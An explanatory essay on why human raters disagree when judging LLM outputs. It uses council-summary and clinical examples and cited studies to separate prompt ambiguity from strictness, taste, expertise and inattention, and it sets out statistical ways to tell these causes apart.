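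The same thing happens in the high group. When messages were grouped by the scores of only five of their six raters, the sixth no longer agreed perfectly with the others in the high group. Alpha was 0.93 for "what" and 0.76 for "why." Some messages had probably looked clear-cut only because six people happened to choose the same number. The reverse must also occur, since one careless rater is enough to put an unambiguous message in the low group.

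The Ghent study has no breakdown of this kind, but the spread of its consensus figures gives a rough idea. For a quarter of the content items, consensus was 67.7% or less, so at most 21 of the 31 clinicians agreed. For a quarter of the medication items, it was 58.1% or less, a split of 18 to 13 or closer. Readers can't see these splits from the coefficients of 0.945 and 0.908. For someone revising the prompt, a list of the items with near-even splits would be far more useful than either coefficient.

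### Generous definitions of agreement

Sometimes agreement is high only because it is defined in a way that makes it easy to reach. In *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal* (Kokkas, Wang and colleagues, 2026), experts assessed 24 research papers on a possible link between a virus and breast cancer, to create a standard for judging LLMs on the same task. Three experts answered each multiple-choice question about a paper. They reached "consensus" in 310 of 336 cases (92%), but Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.34.

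Consensus here meant that at least two of the three raters chose the same answer, which can often happen by chance. Many of the questions asked whether a paper fulfilled a criterion, refuted it, left it uncertain or did not examine it. If three people picked among these four answers at random, at least two would match 62.5% of the time. If one answer drew 70% of the choices and the others drew 10% each, at least two would match 87% of the time.

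Kokkas and colleagues considered alpha misleading because a single different answer among three greatly affects it, so they replaced it with the share of pairs that match. This measure is stricter than their consensus figure, and the experts scored well on it, with all three giving the same answer in most cases. But it doesn't correct for chance, so it cannot show how much of the agreement came from popular answers.

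Agreement can also look high when near misses count as agreement. In *Visible AI assistant outputs in psychosocial risk management* (Çögenli, 2026), two raters scored 240 outputs from AI assistants that had been given workplace problems, such as excessive workload. They gave the same score to 153 outputs (63.7%) and were within one point of each other on 239 (99.6%), but weighted kappa was 0.364.

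The scale had only three points, so two raters could differ by more than one point only if one chose the lowest score and the other the highest. Çögenli advises caution with the 99.6% for this reason. Two people choosing scores at random would be within one point of each other 78% of the time. If both rarely used the lowest score, they would be within one point almost every time, however little attention they paid to the text.

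Each rater also used the scores to place each of the 60 conversations in one of three categories, from "structurally usable" to "problematic," and one-point differences led them to choose different categories for 24. These 24 were all the conversations with Gemini and Le Chat. The raters agreed on every conversation with ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek. They seem to have drawn the line between "usable" and "partially usable" in different places, with the answers from Gemini and Le Chat falling between the two lines.

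### The same score for different reasons

Agreement on an overall score may also hide disagreement about what was good or bad. Anna and Ben could both rate a council summary "good" rather than "very good," Anna because it left out the vote on the parking fee and Ben because it gave the wrong route for the bus. Their scores would count as a perfect match on every measure of agreement. If the prompt was unclear about whether to include postponed votes, no one could tell from their scores.

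A study could detect this by recording why each rater chose a score. People who hadn't seen the scores could sort the reasons into categories, and the researchers could then check whether raters who gave the same score gave the same reasons. With enough ratings from each person, a researcher can also estimate how much each section of a summary affects that person's overall score, without needing written explanations. One GP's scores might depend mainly on the medication list, for instance, and a surgeon's on the account of the operation.

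The Ghent study does not settle the question. Its written explanations were too inconsistent to analyze, and they concerned only single items. The regression of the overall score on the yes-or-no answers allows for some clinicians being stricter than others, but it assumes that a rise in "yes" answers about content affects every clinician's score equally. It also treats content from all sections alike. A better model could be fitted to the existing data, because each of the 930 overall scores comes with the same clinician's answers to 33 content questions about the same summary.

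Deschepper and colleagues report how far clinicians agreed on the type of error in a single item. Fleiss' kappa was 0.198 for missing information, 0.202 for irrelevant details and 0.235 for hallucinations. These values are low, partly because some errors were rare (only 3% of content answers were "hallucination"). They make it plausible that clinicians who gave the same overall score had noticed different faults, but they are not direct evidence of this.

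In a study by Kokkas and colleagues, experts mostly gave similar ratings, from 1 to 5, for the strength of a paper's evidence. But when they listed the most important factors in the paper's methods, an LLM judge found little overlap between their answers. The researchers read the answers and found that the experts had made different points that did not contradict each other. The study did not separately compare the answers of experts who gave the same rating, so those answers may have overlapped more.

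The experts also had to tick reasons for their verdicts from a list, and on most of these questions no two of them made the same selection. Some ticked "appropriate methodology" where others ticked "inappropriate methodology." Kokkas and colleagues suspect that the experts were confused by being able to choose several options, so the different selections may not mean that their reasons differed. The LLMs also had trouble with this type of question and often returned the whole list without choosing any options.

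## How does an unclear prompt divide raters who read the same output?

A rater who judges an output against a prompt has to do five things:

1. Read the prompt.
2. Settle on what it means.
3. Work out what a correct output would contain.
4. Compare the actual output with that.
5. Answer the question on the form.

Two careful raters can differ at step 2 and still each be consistent in every later step. In the council example, Anna takes "decisions" to mean adopted measures, finds all three in the summary and answers that it is complete. Ben also expects the summary to include the postponed parking fee, so he answers that it is incomplete. Checking again would not change their answers, because neither overlooked anything.

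A rater can also misread a clear instruction. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023), which deals with people who label toxic comments online, calls this "template misunderstanding." It separates this from "template ambiguity," where the instructions don't define the correct choice for a case, so nobody can say that a rater chose wrongly.

Step 2 is easy to miss. *From Contract Drafting to Software Specification* (Berry, Kamsties and Krieger, 2003), a handbook on ambiguity, describes "unrecognized disambiguation," in which a reader takes the first meaning that comes to mind as the only one. Two programmers can then write code for the same specification under different assumptions, each confident of being right. The Ghent clinicians could phone or email questions during their work, but a rater who sees only one meaning would not know to ask.

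An experiment on everyday words suggests that people also overestimate how many others think as they do. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked 1,799 people to compare animals or politicians, for example whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. When asked the same question again, people repeated their answer 88% of the time, but two people picked at random gave the same answer only 50% of the time. Participants typically guessed that about two-thirds of the others would agree with them, even when almost nobody did. Comparing animals is a looser task than applying a prompt, so the 50% figure is a poor guide to how often raters agree, but raters may well be similarly overconfident.

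Consistent raters can disagree in a very regular way. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a study of AI responses on mental health, three experts scored the same responses on a five-point scale. When one expert gave a response a 4 for boundaries, another gave it a 2 in 163 of 170 cases, a pattern that random slips would not produce. The experts disagreed about a rating criterion, not a prompt. They may have had different ideas of what good boundaries are, or one may have applied the same idea more strictly.

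### Ambiguity and vagueness

These two explanations correspond to ambiguity and vagueness. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, call an instruction ambiguous if it gives too little information to identify a single interpretation, and vague if it does not make clear where to draw the line.

"List the decisions" is ambiguous because a postponed vote counts as a decision under one reading but not under the other. "Keep the summary short" is vague. Two raters, Anna and Ben, both know it refers to length, but Anna might accept up to 100 words and Ben up to 200, so they would disagree about a 150-word summary.

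When an instruction is vague, one rater is consistently stricter than the other. Ben accepts every summary that is short enough for Anna, and a few more. When an instruction is ambiguous, the raters' preferences can reverse, so that neither is stricter. If the question is whether the list contains the decisions and nothing else, Anna accepts a list without the postponed vote and rejects one with it, while Ben does the opposite.

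Verheyen and Storms (2013), in *A Mixture Approach to Vagueness and Ambiguity*, used this difference to study ordinary words. They gave 250 first-year psychology students eight categories, such as sports and fish, and asked which of 24 candidates belonged in each. They then used a statistical model to test whether one ranking of the candidates, with a different cut-off for each student, could explain the answers. One ranking was enough for fruits, vegetables and furniture, but the other five categories required at least two groups of students with different rankings. For sports, one group (51%) and the other (49%) disagreed about whether hiking or darts was the better example. For fish, one group (79%) found whales more plausible than oysters, and the other (21%) found the reverse.

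The students were all taking the same course at one university, and the words were familiar, so ambiguity can arise without technical language or a mixed panel. The groups' rankings were still fairly similar, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.91. They differed mainly on particular candidates, much as Anna and Ben differ only on the parking fee.

A term can remain vague after its ambiguity is resolved. Verheyen and Storms point out that judges may agree to define baldness by the number of hairs and still disagree on how few hairs make a person bald.

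Philosophers also distinguish ambiguity from generality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives the example "I ordered filet mignon", which does not specify whether the meat should be cooked, but not because the words have two meanings. A customer would object to raw meat in a restaurant but not at a butcher shop. Prompts also leave out a great deal, and readers fill the gaps from the setting they have in mind. If a GP and a surgeon have different settings in mind, a general instruction can divide them just as an ambiguous one would.

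### Questions with more than one correct answer

Guerdan and colleagues developed their framework for evaluations in which an LLM and human raters answer the same closed question. The "instruction text" is the written task, including the possible answers. Raters see only this text, interpret it and give the answer that is correct under their interpretation. The "valid response set" contains every answer that is correct under at least one reasonable interpretation.

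In one example, raters judge whether "William is such a Cheesehead!" is a derogatory remark. An American rater may take "Cheesehead" as an affectionate name for a fan of the Green Bay Packers football team and answer no. A Dutch rater may know it as a slur from the Second World War and answer yes. The valid response set is therefore {yes, no}.

Evaluations usually combine the raters' answers into a single "gold label" and count any other answer as wrong. Guerdan and colleagues instead define true performance as the share of questions to which the LLM gives a valid answer. Suppose 20 of 100 questions have two valid answers, and an LLM gives a valid answer to all 100. If it matches the gold label on only half of those 20, it scores 90% when its true performance is 100%. In a simulation with artificial data, scoring against the gold label underestimated performance, and the gap grew with the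 share of questions that had more than one valid answer. This follows almost directly from the definition, which also counts valid answers that differ from the gold label as correct.

A forced choice between "yes" and "no" can also hide that some raters find both answers reasonable. In their 2025 paper on LLM judges, Guerdan and colleagues therefore separate three sources of variation in ratings: different interpretations, lapses of attention, and having to pick one answer. Suppose 40% of raters think only "yes" is right, 20% think only "no" is right, and 40% find both reasonable. If three-quarters of that last group tick "yes," the result is 70% "yes," the same as if 70% of raters thought only "yes" was right and 30% thought only "no" was.

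In *A Methodology for Automatic Identification of Nocuous Ambiguity*, Yang, de Roeck and colleagues (2010) showed 17 computing professionals phrases from real software requirements and let them answer "ambiguous" as a third option. One phrase was "electrical characteristics and interface," where "electrical" may or may not apply to the interface. Four people thought it did, four thought it did not, and nine chose "ambiguous." A yes-or-no form would have made those nine pick a side, and their answers would have looked like firm opinions.

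### When the output is a free text

Guerdan and colleagues state that their framework covers only forced-choice tasks, which excludes summarization and open-ended questions. A yes-or-no question has at most two valid answers, but each reading of a prompt to summarize a council meeting allows its own set of valid summaries, too many to list.

The valid response set is still useful for the rating itself, because a question about a finished summary is usually closed. The table shows how Anna and Ben would answer "Does the list contain what the prompt calls for, and nothing else?"

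| List in the summary | Anna: adopted measures only | Ben: postponed votes too | Valid response set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget, bus route, permit | Yes | No, a decision is missing | {yes, no} |
| Budget, bus route, permit, postponed fee | No, the fee is irrelevant | Yes | {yes, no} |
| Budget and bus route | No | No | {no} |
| All adopted measures, from a meeting that postponed nothing | Yes | Yes | {yes} |

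The ambiguous prompt is the same in all four cases, but Anna and Ben disagree in only two. They agree when the list leaves out the permit, because it fails under both readings, and when the council postponed nothing, because both readings then require the same list. A prompt writer who tested the prompt on a few meetings where nothing was postponed would find nothing wrong with it. This fits Xu and Jurgens's general point about annotation, that the same text can be unambiguous under one formulation of the task and ambiguous under another.

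Ambiguity also does little harm if nearly everyone chooses the same reading. Yang, de Roeck and colleagues call an ambiguity "nocuous" only if readers interpret the text differently. In one of their sentences, "they" could grammatically have meant either supervisors or tasks, but 12 of 13 readers chose the supervisors.

Accepting any summary that fits a reasonable reading would be fair to the model, but it may not help the user. If the official needs the postponed votes for the next agenda, a list without them is useless to him, even if Anna's reading is reasonable. Someone also has to decide which readings are reasonable, and for a hospital summary that probably takes clinical knowledge.

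### A model with two readings

An unclear prompt can divide raters even when none of them makes a mistake. Suppose a prompt has two readings, A and B, and the output satisfies only A. If a share p of raters choose A and the rest choose B, everyone who chose A answers "yes" and everyone who chose B answers "no."

Two raters picked at random agree if both chose A, which has a probability of p × p, or if both chose B, which has a probability of (1 − p) × (1 − p). Their expected agreement is:

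agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

| Share of raters who choose reading A | Pairs that agree |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 52% |
| 69% | 57% |
| 80% | 68% |
| 90% | 82% |
| 100% | 100% |

The formula assumes a large pool of raters. In a small panel, pairwise agreement is lower because raters cannot be paired with themselves. For example, a three-to-two split among five raters gives 40% agreement, rather than the 52% the formula predicts.

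Even if only one rater in ten chooses the other reading of a prompt, almost one pair of raters in five disagrees. The median consensus on medication content in the Ghent study was 69.4%, which corresponds to 57% agreement between pairs. Two readings of instructions such as "temporary medication" could produce a split of that size even if every rater answered carefully, though the study does not show how much of the split they caused.

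Adding raters reduces the effect of random mistakes but not of different readings of the prompt. The next table shows how often the majority of a panel gives the answer the prompt writer would consider correct in two situations. In the first, all raters understand the prompt as its writer intended, but each accidentally gives the wrong answer 20% of the time. In the second, no rater makes accidental mistakes, but only 31% choose the intended reading.

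| Panel size | Random slips | Different readings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 31% |
| 3 | 90% | 23% |
| 5 | 94% | 18% |
| 31 | over 99.9% | 1% |

The majority of a 31-rater panel is almost always right when raters disagree because of random slips. When they disagree because they read the prompt differently, the majority almost always follows the more popular reading, and more reliably so as the panel grows. Here the writer intended the less popular reading, so the majority is almost always wrong by the writer's standard. It would almost always be right if the writer had intended the popular one.

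*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), a paper on training models with human ratings, states that combining ratings works when raters have a common understanding of what they are evaluating, hold stable views, and use a form that records those views without distortion. Disagreement is then mostly random error, and averaging recovers the signal. An ambiguous prompt violates the first condition, even if the raters are attentive and the form is well designed.

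Raters may also switch between readings. Verheyen, White and Égré (2019), in *Revealing Criterial Vagueness in Inconsistencies*, had 60 students judge 132 pairs, such as chess and sports, in two separate sessions. The students often changed their answers, and the researchers attribute several of these changes to students using different criteria in the two sessions. In the two-readings model, switching would not change the agreement between raters. If everyone chose a reading afresh each time, with a 69% chance of choosing A, two raters would still agree 57% of the time, and a rater who judged the same summary twice would agree with herself only that often.

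### Errors that count against the model

An LLM also has to interpret an ambiguous prompt to produce an output, and nothing ensures that the raters will interpret it the same way.

In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied how models handle requirements that a prompt leaves out. They collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks, such as giving travel advice, and wrote prompts that included only some of them. In 41.1% of cases, models met an omitted requirement almost every time (at least 98% of outputs). They did this more often for format requirements (70.7%) than for requirements that apply only under certain conditions, such as a warning about the weather (22.9%). Newer models probably guess better than those they tested, which dated from 2024 and early 2025. But when raters disagree about what a prompt means, no guess can satisfy all of them.

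A model's default can also change without any change to the prompt. When the researchers switched from the May 2024 version of GPT-4o to the August version, outputs became 48% less likely to be easy to skim if the prompt did not request it. An update could also change which reading of an ambiguous instruction a model follows. If 69% of raters choose reading A and the rest choose B, a model that switches from A to B would drop 38 points, from 69% "yes" answers to 31%, even though both readings are reasonable. A comparison of two models could mislead for the same reason, because the model whose default matches the majority's reading would score higher.

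The rating form determines how the disagreement appears in the results. On the Ghent form, clinicians who answered "no" about content could choose missing information, irrelevant details or a hallucination as the reason, all of which are faults in the output. The form had no category for an unclear instruction, though clinicians could mention one in the open question at the end.

In the council example, Ben would report missing information if the model listed only adopted measures, and Anna would report irrelevant details if it also listed the postponed vote. Anna might also call the postponed vote a hallucination if it appeared under the heading "Decisions" as "parking fee: spring." Ben would understand that the council will return to the question in spring, but Anna, who expects only adopted measures under that heading, would understand that the council introduced a fee, which the minutes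 do not say.

An unclear specification then appears in the results as a model error. Someone who sees a high rate of missing information might look for a more capable model when rewording one line of the prompt would have been enough. *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models* (Zhou and Shbita, 2026) similarly reports that tests of how well models follow complex instructions offer few ways to tell whether a model misinterpreted the user's intent, lacked the necessary knowledge or made a series of smaller errors. If the instruction had two reasonable readings, it may be wrong to say that the model misinterpreted it.

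The ratings do not reveal a misreading that the model and all the raters share. If they all take "decisions" to mean adopted measures, every rater answers "yes" and agreement is perfect, but the official also wanted the postponed votes and did not get them.

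## How can one tell whether the prompt or something else divides the raters?

A near-even split on one item looks the same whatever caused it. If 18 clinicians accept a medication list and 13 reject it, the two groups may have read the prompt differently, but the 13 may also be stricter, know more about the drugs, or have missed a line. To tell these causes apart, a researcher has to look at how the same people rated other items and whether they give the same answer when they rate an item twice.

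| Cause | Where raters disagree | When a rater repeats an item |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear prompt | On items that depend on one instruction, with the same people on the same side | Usually the same answer |
| Unclear rating criterion | On one rating question, whichever prompt produced the output | Usually the same answer |
| Strictness or leniency | On nearly all items, in the same direction | Usually the same answer |
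| Taste | On matters such as length and format, even if raters agree on what the prompt asked for | Usually the same answer |
| Missing expertise | Between experts and lay raters, on items that take knowledge to judge | Often the same answer |
| Inattention | On scattered items, including easy ones | Often a different answer |
| Opinions made up on the spot | On items that give little basis for a view, or several | Often a different answer |

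These are tendencies, and several causes can affect one item. Unclear prompts and unclear criteria are especially hard to separate. One way to do so is to ask raters the same question about outputs from several prompts. If they disagree about whether the output is "complete" every time, the criterion is probably unclear. The Ghent study used only one prompt, so it does not allow this comparison.

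Repeated ratings can expose inattention, but they do little to reveal differing interpretations. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) note that one rater may, for example, always take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Both will be consistent, so the researchers recommend interviewing raters about how they understand the criteria, or testing statistically whether a question works the same way in different groups.

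### What studies have found about each cause

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counts the causes of disagreement in two datasets where people judged pairs of LLM responses to the same prompt. The paper first appeared in 2024, so the responses come from models of that year or earlier. In MultiPref, four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five people scored each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness.

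Preferences counted as diverging if raters disagreed about which response was better, unless all of them saw at most a slight difference. Preferences diverged for 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers read 100 diverging cases from each dataset to draw up a list of ten causes in four classes.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task underspecification | Responses follow different valid readings of the prompt | 20% | 22% |
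| Response style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| | Format | 20% | 32% |
| | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| | One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Hallucinations and other faults | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to about 160% because a case could have several causes. The prompt "Pretend you are a postgresql server" is an example of underspecification. One response described itself as a robust database, while the other showed a command line and waited for input.

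Underspecified prompts are therefore a common cause, but differences over style are more common. The two can be hard to separate. When asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one model wrote 356 words and another wrote 53. Zhang and colleagues attributed the raters' disagreement to length, but the raters had to rely on taste because the prompt did not say how long the answer should be. More specific prompts could probably settle more than a fifth of these disagreements, although few people would want to put a word limit in every question.

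The figures also depend on the researchers' judgment, since they inferred the causes of disagreement from the texts and did not ask the raters. When three of the researchers labeled 50 new cases from each dataset, their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.59 for one and 0.58 for the other. The percentages do not apply to a study like the one in Ghent, where raters judged one output at a time.

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested whether raters still disagree about the same texts when the task changes. They took 720 conversations from a 2022 Anthropic dataset, each with two responses. The raters, 33 computer science graduate students, scored each response from 1 to 5 and, at another time, chose the better of the two and said how much better it was. Two people rated each conversation, the same two in both formats.

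Agreement was similar in the two formats, with weighted kappas of 0.48 for single ratings and 0.43 for comparisons, but the raters disagreed about mostly different texts. Dsouza and Kovatchev called a text ambiguous if the two scores were at least three points apart, which happened for about 10% of the single ratings and 13% of the comparisons. The overlap between these two sets was 0.25, where 1 means identical sets and about 0.11 would be expected by chance. Some texts seem to divide people in either format, but they are a minority.

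Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that disagreement depends more on the design of the task than on the individual text, but unclear prompts could still be a cause. If two responses follow the same reading of a prompt, a rater who prefers the other reading may give both a low score, yet choose the same one as everyone else when comparing them. Differences in strictness also largely disappear in a comparison. Raters had to rate "quality", which the instructions deliberately left undefined, so they may have understood it differently in each format.

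The raters were not very consistent with themselves, either. When a person scored two responses and also compared them directly, their two judgments agreed only 60% of the time (counting ties as a third answer). Two different people using the same format agreed about as often, 54% of the time for ratings and 59% for comparisons.

The study also used LLMs as raters, but none had more than 8 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. They mostly disagreed about different texts than people did. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports a different pattern for 13 models. In the studies with more reliable human ratings, a model agreed with a person about 89% of the time when two other people had agreed on the text, and 66% when they had not. Unlike the first study, this one compares models with people rather than with each other, but its results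 suggest that many texts or instructions are hard for both models and people.

More direct evidence about prompts comes from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analyzed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether a chatbot's answer met a given criterion. Usually two physicians judged each answer on a criterion, and physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Another group of physicians had tagged some of the users' messages for uncertainty. If a message lacked context or was ambiguous, the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high as for a message without uncertainty. Genuine medical uncertainty made no difference (1.01 times).

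In the physician study, missing context and ambiguous phrasing explain only about 3% of the variance in disagreement. This measure can make large effects look small because each case either divides the physicians or does not. Suppose they disagree on 20% of clear messages. An odds ratio of 2.55 raises this to 39% for unclear ones. If half of all messages are unclear, this near-doubling explains only about 4% of the variance. The finding is a correlation, because nobody rewrote the messages to see whether disagreement fell.

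In the same data, strictness appears to matter little among physicians. Differences in strictness account for 2.4% of the variance in judgments, the choice of criterion accounts for 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% is specific to the case. This remainder includes real differences between good and bad answers as well as disagreement. Pairs of physicians disagreed about 22% of the time, which implies that disagreement makes up about 61% of the total variance. Strictness would then explain roughly 4% of the disagreement. Removing the votes of seven physicians with unusual ratings lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

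Missing expertise can matter far more when a panel includes lay raters. SummEval is a 2021 dataset of machine-written summaries rated by both experts and crowdworkers. According to *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026), the two groups' average ratings hardly correlate. The experts' scores vary mainly with the system that wrote the summary, and the crowdworkers' scores mainly with the source article. The weak correlation alone is not enough to tell whether the crowdworkers were unable to judge the summaries or understood the criteria differently. Borgohain and Mariathas found no effect when physicians rated cases in their own specialty, but they had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had rated.

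*Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) studied attention by blurring the text on the screen so that people had to move the mouse over the words to read them. Three participants compared the two responses in each of 1,000 pairs, and their agreement had an alpha of 0.25. Those who disagreed had looked at 57% of the words and those who agreed at 58%, so skimming does not seem to explain the disagreement. Participants who disagreed read slightly more slowly and went back and forth between the responses more often, which looks more like indecision than carelessness. The study recruited only people with good records and dropped trials with almost no reading, so it provides little evidence about raters who hardly try.

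Participants returned to the prompt in only 26% of trials, which leaves few chances to notice a second meaning.

People also give ratings when they have no real opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues divide ratings into four types:

- **Non-attitudes:** the rater has no view and answers because the task requires it.
- **Constructed preferences:** the rater forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out at that moment.
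- **Measurement artifacts:** the answer reflects a fault in the task or a misunderstanding of it.
- **Genuine preferences:** the rater has a real view, though it may not be fully settled.

One analysis examined people in PRISM, a 2024 dataset of ratings from 0 to 100, who had scored an identical response more than once and changed their score by at least 15 points. Of 44 such cases, it classified 57% as non-attitudes, 32% as constructed preferences, 9% as measurement artifacts and 2% as genuine preferences. One person gave 10, 50 and 100 to the same reply to "Hello." Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

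These percentages describe a small number of inconsistent ratings, not disagreement in general. The researchers selected raters who contradicted themselves, so the 9% does not measure how often people consistently misread a task. Some of the non-attitudes could be inattention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks and varies with the wording and content of the prompt.

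### Separating strictness from interpretation

A Rasch model, named after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch, can separate a rater's general strictness from unusual answers to particular questions. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, use a version with several terms. For yes-or-no questions about summaries, it would be:

log odds of "yes" = quality of the summary − difficulty of the question − severity of the rater

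The odds of a "yes" are the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no." A rater's severity is the same for every question, so a strict rater's odds are lower by the same factor each time. In this invented example, Anna and Ben each answered four questions about the same 100 summaries of council meetings.

| Question | Anna: "yes" | Ben: "yes" | Anna's odds divided by Ben's |
|---|---|---|---|
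| Are the names right? | 90% | 80% | 2.25 |
| Are the amounts right? | 80% | 64% | 2.25 |
| Is the text easy to follow? | 60% | 40% | 2.25 |
| Are all decisions listed? | 80% | 20% | 16 |

Ben is stricter than Anna, and the same difference in severity explains the first three rows. It would also predict that he answers "yes" to the last question 64% of the time, but he does so only 20% of the time. The model needs another term for this gap, an interaction between the rater and the question:

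log odds of "yes" = quality − difficulty − severity − interaction

Differing interpretations appear in the interaction because they affect only some questions. Ben's broader idea of a "decision" makes him reject many lists but doesn't affect his judgment of whether a name is right. But the model estimates severity from all the questions, so Ben's answers about decisions would make him look somewhat stricter in general than he is.

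Sachdeva and Boudol applied this model to nine LLMs that rated social media comments for hate speech. More than 11,000 people had already rated the comments, which provided a scale for comparison. Each LLM answered ten questions, such as whether a comment was insulting or called for violence. All nine marked comments as hateful more readily than the median human, which in this study counts as being less severe.

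Of the 90 interactions between a model and a question, 30 were statistically significant. The models were especially likely to apply the general label "hate speech" but mostly tended not to apply "dehumanize," "violence" and "genocide." Based on examples of the largest disagreements, the researchers suggest that the models interpreted the severe terms more literally than people did and the general label more broadly. A single agreement score would not have revealed this pattern. The raters were all LLMs, though, so the study does not show how large such interactions are among people.

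*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on measuring the reliability of LLM ratings, makes a similar distinction. Differences in severity move all scores up or down, while interactions change the order in which raters rank the responses. Severity is fairly easy to adjust for, but if raters rank the responses differently, someone has to find out why.

An interaction can have causes other than differing interpretations. For example, an accountant might be unusually strict about amounts because she notices more errors. Raters can also interpret a question differently without producing an interaction. If Anna accepts only lists without postponed votes and Ben only lists with them, they could disagree about every summary but each answer "yes" to half of them, and the interaction for that question would be zero. A researcher has to compare their answers summary by summary to detect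 this.

### Checking each question

In *A Language Model–Powered Simulated Patient With Automated Feedback for History Taking* (2024), Holderried, Stegemann-Philipps and colleagues traced low agreement to particular category names. They had 106 medical students interview a chatbot that played a patient. GPT-4 and one human rater then checked which of more than 40 topics each student had covered. Kappa between the two raters was 0.832 overall but below 0.6 for eight topics, which two of the researchers examined individually.

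| Topic | Kappa | GPT-4: covered | Human: covered | Probable explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | 0.25 | 30% | 13% | Overlaps with "disability degree" |
| Current weight | 0.20 | 79% | 29% | GPT-4 accepted any question about weight |
| Kidney | 0.20 | 66% | 30% | Overlaps with "urination" |
| Stomach or intestines | 0.15 | 69% | 18% | Overlaps with "bowel movements" |
| Metabolism | 0.47 | 8% | 14% | Different ideas of what the term covers |
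| Infections | 0.43 | 21% | 35% | Could mean recent infections or infectious diseases |
| Blood disorders | 0.49 | 1% | 3% | Rarely covered |
| Rheumatism | 0.43 | 2% | 7% | Rarely covered |

"Severity" came from a standard set of questions about pain, but this patient's script used it for how much the illness restricted daily life. "Disability degree" meant much the same thing. Holderried and colleagues suggest renaming "Severity" to make clear that it refers to a pain score. For the last two topics, they blame low prevalence rather than the wording.

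GPT-4 marked current weight as covered in 79% of conversations and the human in 29%. With those percentages, the highest possible kappa is 0.20, which is also the actual value. GPT-4 must therefore have marked the topic as covered in practically every conversation where the human did, and in many others. This fits the explanation that GPT-4 used a looser standard. For severity, the highest possible kappa is 0.52, well above the actual 0.25. The figures imply that the human marked about five conversations that GPT-4 did not, so a looser standard cannot be the whole explanation.

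One of the two people who looked for explanations was also the human rater, and the researchers did not test whether their suggested changes would improve agreement. Newer models have long since replaced GPT-4, but people could have had the same trouble with these category names.

Low agreement on a question is not always so easy to explain. In *Quality and readability of AI-generated information on bipolar disorder*, Karakaya (2026) had a psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist use a 20-question checklist to rate 180 answers collected from ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek in October 2025. The ICC for the total score was 0.57, but the kappas for individual questions ranged from 0 to 1. Six questions had no kappa because their ratings never varied.

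The raters probably did not disagree because one was stricter overall. A constant gap between their scores would lower the ICC, which measured absolute agreement, but not the ordinary correlation, yet the ICC was almost the same as the correlation (0.58). Karakaya attributes the low kappas to questions that required interpretation, such as whether an answer emphasized its key messages or was well organized. This is plausible, but Karakaya did not ask the raters how they understood these questions. The two kappas of exactly 0 could also mean that one rater gave the same answer every time.

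The clearest example of an unclear criterion is in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), in which three examiners graded 15 essays on three questions under the rules of the Thai bar exam. Alpha was 0.36 overall. It was 0.75 for two of the questions but −0.34 for the third, where the rules did not specify how to grade an essay that reached the correct conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law. Two examiners gave three such essays 6 to 8 points out of 10, and the other gave them 1 or 2.

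That examiner was not generally strict, since all three gave similar grades on the other questions. The low overall alpha came from a single gap in the rules. With only five essays per question, the exact figures are uncertain, but adding a rule for missing citations would clearly help more than replacing an examiner.

### A procedure for finding the cause

These studies suggest a five-step procedure, though none of them included every step. The instruction "show temporary medication" from the Ghent prompt can illustrate it.

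To find the items with low agreement, one can sort them by how close the raters came to an even split, rather than by kappa, which can be low just because nearly everyone said "yes." One can then group these items by the instruction they depend on and check which raters were on each side. If the same clinicians reject the medication list in letter after letter, they may share an interpretation. If they also give more "no" answers everywhere else, they are probably just strict. If the sides keep changing, inattention or indecision is more likely.

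**2. Raters can write down their interpretations.** Each rater should work alone and apply their interpretation to a few test cases, such as an antibiotic that a patient received only in the hospital. The test cases matter because two people can define the term as "drugs taken for a short time" and still apply it differently. Someone who has not seen the ratings should then group the interpretations.

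If raters who interpret the instruction one way mostly answer "yes" and those who interpret it another way mostly answer "no", the wording is a likely cause. If everyone interprets it the same way but the answers still differ, the cause is more likely to be taste, strictness, expertise or inattention. Raters may also invent an interpretation afterwards to justify their answer, so it would be better to ask some of them how they interpret the instruction before they see any summaries.

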